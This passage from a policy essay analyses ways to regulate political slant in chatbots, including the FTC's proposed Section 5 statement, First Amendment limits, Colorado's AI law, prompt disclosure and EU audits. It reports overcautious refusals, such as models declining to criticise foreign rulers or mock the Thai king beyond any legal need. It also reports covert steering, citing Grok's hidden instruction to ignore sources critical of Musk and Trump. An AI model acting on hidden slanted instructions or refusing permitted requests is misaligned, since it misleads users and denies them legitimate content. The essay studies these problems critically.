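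| Audits of effects on public debate | Regular tests, and steps to reduce any harm they find | The company, outside auditors and a regulator | Call criticism of the government a harm |
| Plurality | Several independent chatbots that people can realistically choose between | A competition authority or a public funder | Pay for friendly chatbots and break up unfriendly companies |

### Required neutrality

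A law requiring neutral answers would help Keller most directly, but a court would need a definition of neutrality it could apply. The American procurement order avoids part of the problem by covering only what the government buys. A contract clause the government proposed in June 2026 would repeat the order's demand for neutrality, according to *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a free-market think tank (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026). If the same clause applied to every chatbot, an official would have to decide whether "fetus" or "unborn child" is the neutral term.

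A narrower law could require only even-handedness, which mirrored prompts can test without anyone deciding which side is right. But even such a law would outlaw a chatbot like Gab's Arya, whose makers, and presumably many of its users, want it to take sides.

The usual reason for imposing neutrality on a private company is that people can't easily go elsewhere. Under the Fairness Doctrine, the United States used to require broadcasters to cover public controversies fairly, largely because there were few frequencies to share. In June 1987 President Reagan vetoed a bill to write the doctrine into law, and regulators abolished it that August. Szóka and colleagues treat this history as a warning against policing chatbots for fairness. A neutrality law for chatbots, like the Fairness Doctrine, wouldn't need to treat the product as an actor separate from its owner. But it would need evidence that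 people depend on a particular chatbot, and there is little such evidence so far.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, wants to use an existing law to act against undisclosed steering. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices.

The proposal began with an attempt to get rid of state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which gave the FTC 90 days to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that the FTC missed that deadline by almost four months. The FTC published a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026. Both of its commissioners had voted for the statement, and the FTC asked for comments by the end of the month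 (FTC, 2026).

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), a law firm's analysis, and PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describe the argument in detail. It has six steps:

1. A company deceives people if something it states, omits or does is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about a material point, meaning one that could affect the consumer's decisions.
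2. AI companies have promised, partly in words and partly by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. The FTC quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
3. Consumers rely on this promise. The FTC cites a figure that more than 90% of users don't check the answers any further.
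4. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other aim therefore risks deceiving them. The FTC imagines a developer who trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts. The company's motive makes no difference.
5. The company can avoid liability by disclosing the aim. A line in the terms of service isn't enough, and the further the aim is from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.
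6. A state can't require a company to deceive its customers, so Section 5 overrides any state law that does.

The proposal doesn't treat ordinary hallucinations as deceptive, because they result from the limits of the technology rather than from a hidden aim. A company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they occur.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) isn't in force. At the end of August the official record still listed it as proposed, with no effective date, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. A final version would set out which cases the FTC intends to bring, but it wouldn't bind companies as a regulation does, and the FTC would still have to win those cases.

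### The case for the Commission

People can't look inside a chatbot to see what its maker told it to do. A user who gets a slanted answer may never find out, and so has no reason to stop using it. Buyers of olive oil have a similar problem, since few can taste whether it is diluted, and this is why the law punishes false labels. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a think tank's submission, points out that Americans use these systems for financial, legal and medical questions, and treats their integrity as a matter of consumer protection.

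The FTC also doesn't need to rule on which opinions are correct. Moriarty, who advised a previous head of the agency, explains that Section 5 would apply to what companies claim about their models, not to what the models write. A company could sell a "woke" chatbot as long as it didn't claim or imply otherwise.

Grok is a better example than any the FTC imagined. In February 2025 its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that say Musk or Trump spreads misinformation. If xAI was advertising Grok as truth-seeking at the time, a user who asked who spreads misinformation on X had good reason to feel misled. The FTC could prove that the instruction existed without deciding whether Musk or Trump has ever spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee for the instruction, but a company is generally responsible to its customers for what its employees do to the product.

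In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026), a former FTC official, rejects much of the proposal but agrees with this part. He thinks people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers' aims differed materially from what users expect. He also supports the FTC's strict view of fine print and its exception for hallucinations.

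### Did anybody promise neutrality?

Civil-liberties groups and free-market groups often disagree about regulation, but both told the FTC to withdraw or rewrite the statement. Many of their objections concern the supposed promise.

American law lets companies make boasts that are too vague to measure or disprove, such as "truth-seeking". Lawyers call this puffery. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a conservative video producer's claim that YouTube had falsely advertised its commitment to free speech, ruling that such statements were opinions or puffery. Szóka and colleagues add that encyclopedias promised far more than chatbots do. In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* offered readers knowledge without political or religious "prejudice or bias of any kind", yet the FTC has never policed an encyclopedia's objectivity. In 2004 the agency's chairman, a Republican, refused to investigate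 whether Fox News was really "Fair and Balanced", because he couldn't do so without judging the news itself.

The FTC can act when a claim is easy to disprove. Szóka and colleagues describe its case against Agora Financial, which sold a book about diabetes. The advertisements said the book's programme had nothing to do with changing your diet, although part of it was entirely about diet. The court let the FTC challenge that statement but wouldn't judge the book's medical theories. By the same reasoning, the FTC could act against a company that promised never to give its chatbot instructions about politicians and then did so. It would have much more trouble with a company that merely called its chatbot fair.

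The evidence about consumers is also weak. The 90% figure comes from a magazine article about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked important facts in their conversations with Claude. People may not check because they are busy, or they may check on another website, which a study of conversations wouldn't record. Sayyed argues that the figure may show that people rely on chatbots, but doesn't show what they believe about how chatbots are trained. He wants the FTC to collect evidence, such as surveys, for each company.

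The FTC also assumes that an undistorted answer exists. State Attorneys General (2026) reply that outputs "are not inherently neutral" because companies have always shaped them, starting with the choice of training data. A model that had skipped post-training would be less useful and no more truthful. The lack of a neutral baseline is a serious problem for the claim that companies owe everyone the best possible answer, since nobody can identify that answer on abortion. But it does not excuse a company that hides a specific instruction. There may be no neutral way to write about Musk, but xAI could easily have left that line out of the prompt.

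Sayyed also criticises the choice of examples. The FTC warns about "equity" and "left-wing ideology", but in a footnote it exempts refusals to produce certain unlawful content and limits meant to protect cybersecurity. It doesn't explain why consumers would expect those and not the others. He suggests confining the policy to things the FTC can verify, such as whether a chatbot consulted the sources the company named or followed a limit the company had announced. That version would cover both Grok's prompt and a left-wing equivalent. It wouldn't cover GPT's preference for Democrats unless OpenAI had made a specific claim that the preference disproved.

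A ban of this kind works best if only the company counts as an actor. Someone must have made the promise and known about the hidden aim, and a chatbot can't do either in a way that binds anyone. If a court treated the chatbot as a separate party, the company could argue that it had kept its own promise and that the chatbot was at fault.

### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including slanted speech and much false speech. Advertising gets less protection, and misleading advertising gets none. Whether the FTC's proposal is constitutional therefore depends largely on whether it regulates advertisements for chatbots or the chatbots' answers.

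*In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), a joint submission by the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, makes the fullest case that the proposed policy regulates chatbots' answers. If an agency announced that newspapers implicitly promise the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent warning, hardly anyone would call that consumer protection. The groups see no reason to treat a chatbot differently, and they argue that it doesn't matter that chatbots are sold, because books and films are too.

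They rely heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about state laws that would have restricted how social networks moderate posts. The Supreme Court treated a network's choices about which posts to show, and in what order, as expression. It added that the government may not "un-bias" private speech it considers biased. A developer who selects training documents, writes principles and rewards some answers over others also makes choices about content.

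An editor chooses each article, but a chatbot's maker never sees most of its answers. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this difficulty in *Moody*, asking whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a company leaves decisions about content to a large language model. The Court didn't answer. Szóka and colleagues think the developer is the speaker whenever a chatbot answers a question. In its submission, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) takes the more cautious view that some uses of AI models are protected speech or editorial activity and others aren't.

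The editorial argument gives the strongest protection to a slant that somebody chose, such as a list of beliefs in a system prompt, and much weaker protection to one that came unintentionally from the training data. This is odd, because the deliberate slant is the one people most want the law to stop. The argument is also awkward for companies, because it is hard to see why an answer that is their own speech when the government objects to it should be somebody else's when a person it defames sues.

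A second argument for protecting chatbot output is that Americans have a right to receive information. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation note that this right doesn't depend on the nature of the source. If the government forced every chatbot to drop an argument for rent caps, readers would lose that argument whether or not a machine can speak. This seems the sounder basis for protection because it covers accidental slants as well as deliberate ones and doesn't require treating the chatbot as a speaker with rights of its own.

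Disclosure raises a separate problem because the government can make companies publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products, but it usually can't make them profess an opinion. Under the proposal, a company would escape liability by telling users, in effect, that its chatbot isn't designed to give the best answer. Many developers would sincerely deny that, since they tuned the model believing it would answer better. Sayyed thinks the FTC could solve this by asking only for an accurate description of the system's aims.

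According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably answer that it is targeting misleading commercial statements. That answer is convincing when the agency can prove its case from the advertisement and the company's records, but not when it has to read the chatbot's answers and decide whether they are fair. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, warns of a "Federal Truth Commission" in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026). The danger doesn't depend on who is president, because a later FTC could use the same reasoning against a chatbot's answers on vaccines or climate change. The three advocacy groups promise to oppose that as well.

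Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has objected on First Amendment grounds to regulating a chatbot. When the agency referred a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot to the Justice Department, he dissented and called the complaint's use of Section 5 unconstitutional. Moriarty finds this hard to reconcile with the new statement, although the complaint isn't public and there may be an explanation.

A statement can change chatbots' answers even if it is non-binding and hasn't been adopted. A company that doesn't know what counts as "ideological" may drop whatever might annoy the current FTC, and no court will review those omissions. The refusals to criticise foreign rulers suggest that a model can easily become more cautious than any law requires.

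### Colorado's law

Colorado's AI Act is the FTC's main example of a state law that might force companies to deceive. The original version gave AI companies broad duties to prevent discriminatory results, including unintended ones. xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. On 27 April a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law. In May the legislature replaced it with a version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. PPC Land reports that the FTC thinks the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

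If software that ranks applicants for flats rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, its developer may fear a lawsuit and adjust the rankings without telling the landlords. The FTC would call that deceptive, since the landlords think they are getting the most accurate ranking.

Even if it is, Colorado doesn't require the developer to keep quiet. The developer can obey both laws by adjusting the ranking and telling the landlords. The International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market research centre, knows of no state AI law that is impossible to obey while complying with Section 5. The FTC could still argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purposes of Section 5, because it pushes developers towards changes that are difficult to disclose in full. Courts have become more sceptical of such arguments, and Ferguson once called the doctrine behind them "incoherent", according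 to Moriarty. Section 5 doesn't cover whether a state law is fair to the developer or to the applicants.

In this dispute, the FTC is concerned with systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, which has little to do with chatbots' answers about politics. These systems fit the definition of a societal actor much better than ChatGPT does, because applicants can't avoid them. Colorado nevertheless puts the duties on companies rather than on the systems.

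### Publishing instructions and government requests

Requiring companies to publish their system prompts would address much of the FTC's concern, with less risk of officials judging opinions. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think such a requirement might survive a constitutional challenge. The prompt already exists, so the company wouldn't have to write anything new or take a position on a disputed question. The three groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some disclosure of prompts. They also suggest standard "model cards", which would list technical facts about a model much as a food label lists ingredients. They consider current benchmarks too unreliable for the law to require.

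Grok's history shows why a law requiring companies to publish their chatbots' prompts would need someone to check that those prompts are the ones in use. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, but the instructions it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts that July weren't in the published version. A regulator or outside auditor could compare the published prompt with the one in use without judging its politics.

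Prompts also explain only some slants. GPT chose Democrats even without web search, which suggests that its lean comes from training. Voters would learn little about that lean from a published prompt, and more from test results, the instructions given to raters and a description of the training data. Companies would object that some of this reveals trade secrets, and people could use details of a chatbot's filters to evade them. A sensible law would therefore require companies to publish the political instructions and show the rest only to auditors.

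Companies could also publish what governments ask of them. The Oversight Board has pressed Meta on this since 2021, when it recommended that Meta report how often governments ask it to remove posts for breaking Meta's own rules rather than national law. Such requests can lead Meta to remove posts that officials couldn't legally ban. Chatbot companies could likewise report which government asked for a change, on what subject, whether the request cited a law, and what the company did. Such a report would include Missouri's demand for documents about chatbots that ranked Trump last.

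A report like this would have gaps. China could forbid companies from publishing its requests. And if a model refuses to mock the Thai king only because its developer was cautious, there would be no government request to report. The companies' training instructions would reveal more about such refusals than a list of requests would.

The law can require disclosure without treating the chatbot as an actor, because the company has the records. But viewing the chatbot as an actor does explain who should be able to read them. If a chatbot affects people who never use it, as Grok affects those whose posts it judges, a notice shown only at sign-up will miss many of the people who need it.

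### The European Union's audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act places special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of what the companies have promised. At least once a year, these companies must assess the serious risks their services create, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

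This approach suits Keller's problem better than a lawsuit does. An auditor could examine how a service describes candidates in general, and the company would have to respond even if every sentence were true.

However, the special duties apply only to services that the Commission has formally designated, and it wrote its list with social networks and search engines in mind. Chatbots fit unevenly:

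| Service | Position under the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|
| AI summaries in Google and Bing | Both search engines have been on the list since April 2023, so their owners must consider the risks of the summaries |
| Grok's replies on X | X has been on the list since April 2023, so it must consider the risks of Grok within X |
| Grok's own app and website | X's designation doesn't automatically extend to them |
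| ChatGPT's search function | OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, but the duties begin only after designation |
| ChatGPT answering from training alone | It is doubtful whether this counts as a search engine at all |

In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings on whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform. The main concern was sexualised images of real people, not political slant, but the case could establish that a company must assess a chatbot's risks before deploying it in public threads.

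At that time the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. OpenAI's figure is far above the threshold, but the legal definition of a search engine covers only services that search, in principle, all websites. If a designation covered only answers that use web search, the law could apply to the answer to a question about a candidate on one occasion and not on another, depending on whether ChatGPT searched the web, and the user might not notice whether it had.

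The EU's AI Act adds duties for those who make or deploy AI, whatever service it appears in. It bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. It also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, although the duties for that class didn't yet apply in December 2026. The class would include a campaign's persuasion bot but probably not a general chatbot, even one used by millions of voters, because classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do.

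Developers of the most capable general models must also assess "systemic risks". In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code to help them do so, which lists harmful manipulation of large populations as one of these risks. xAI signed only the chapter that covers this risk, and Meta refused to sign the code. When such a model runs inside a designated platform, the AI Act largely relies on the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. An unintended political lean, or a list that leaves out a candidate, looks more like a risk to civic discourse than like manipulation, so the Digital Services Act is more useful to Keller if it covers her chatbot.

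Effects on public debate are hard to audit, because a survey would miss a shift as small as the one that lost Keller her election. Auditors would do better to test the chatbot's answers and count how many people receive them. They could ask the same question about every candidate, in several languages, with and without search, and record what each answer leaves out. The Oversight Board's comparison of flyers and limericks about different rulers is a good model, because it varied the ruler and kept the request the same.

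The phrase "civic discourse" is also vague enough to be abused. A regulator under political pressure could decide that harsh answers about migration policy endanger civic discourse. Companies can challenge the Commission in court, and the law requires them to consider freedom of expression when they reduce risks. The law would be safer still if it let the regulator require tests and explanations but not particular answers. A company that found a slant against Keller would then have to publish the finding and explain how it planned to respond, and its users and competitors could judge the plan.

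### More chatbots, and ways to contest their answers

Relying on competition avoids having to choose who decides what is fair. Szóka and colleagues argue that users can put the same question to several chatbots, compare their slants and stop using the ones they dislike. *Moody* forbids the American government to correct the balance of private speech, but allows it to enforce competition law so that citizens can get information from many sources.

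Competition between chatbots could have changed the result of Keller's election. One chatbot with a million users moved the margin against her by 2,000 votes, and she lost by 1,500. If five equally popular chatbots had shared those users and only one had the slant, 200 voters would have switched, the margin would have moved by 400 votes, and she would have won by 100. But if all five had found the same short pages from her opponent's campaign, she would still have lost by 1,500. A competition authority would therefore have to look at models, search tools and sources as well as the number of brands.

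Plurality may also leave the two sides further apart, if people choose chatbots that agree with them.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose public AI infrastructure, review councils and rights to contest what a system produces. Public infrastructure could give universities, libraries or cities the computing power to run chatbots without depending on a large company. It could also give a government a chatbot of its own. A public chatbot would need the protections that good public broadcasters have, such as long-term funding and managers whom ministers can't dismiss over an unwelcome answer.

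A right to contest a chatbot's answers would help Keller sooner than a new chatbot would. She could show the company that its answers leave out her cancer treatment, and it would have to reply before the election. But candidates with large staffs would file the most complaints, and some would use them to remove accurate criticism. The right should therefore let people get an explanation and have errors corrected, but not dictate the wording.

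A review council could deal with problems that a single complaint can't show. If 50 candidates complained, the council could check whether their complaints had anything in common. It could become a censor if a government alone appointed its members, and it might never find anything wrong if the companies appointed them. The method that Stray and colleagues used to rank answers suggests that a council should criticise an answer only if members from opposing sides agree.

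None of these proposals requires treating the chatbot as an actor separate from the company. A council would write to xAI, which would have to change Grok's answer. The definition of a societal actor is more useful for deciding which systems need such checks. The Digital Services Act counts users, so it would leave out a chatbot that only 100 housing officers use, even if every family on the waiting list had to meet its requirements. A law based on whether people can avoid a system would include that chatbot, and might exclude a far more popular one that people can easily replace.
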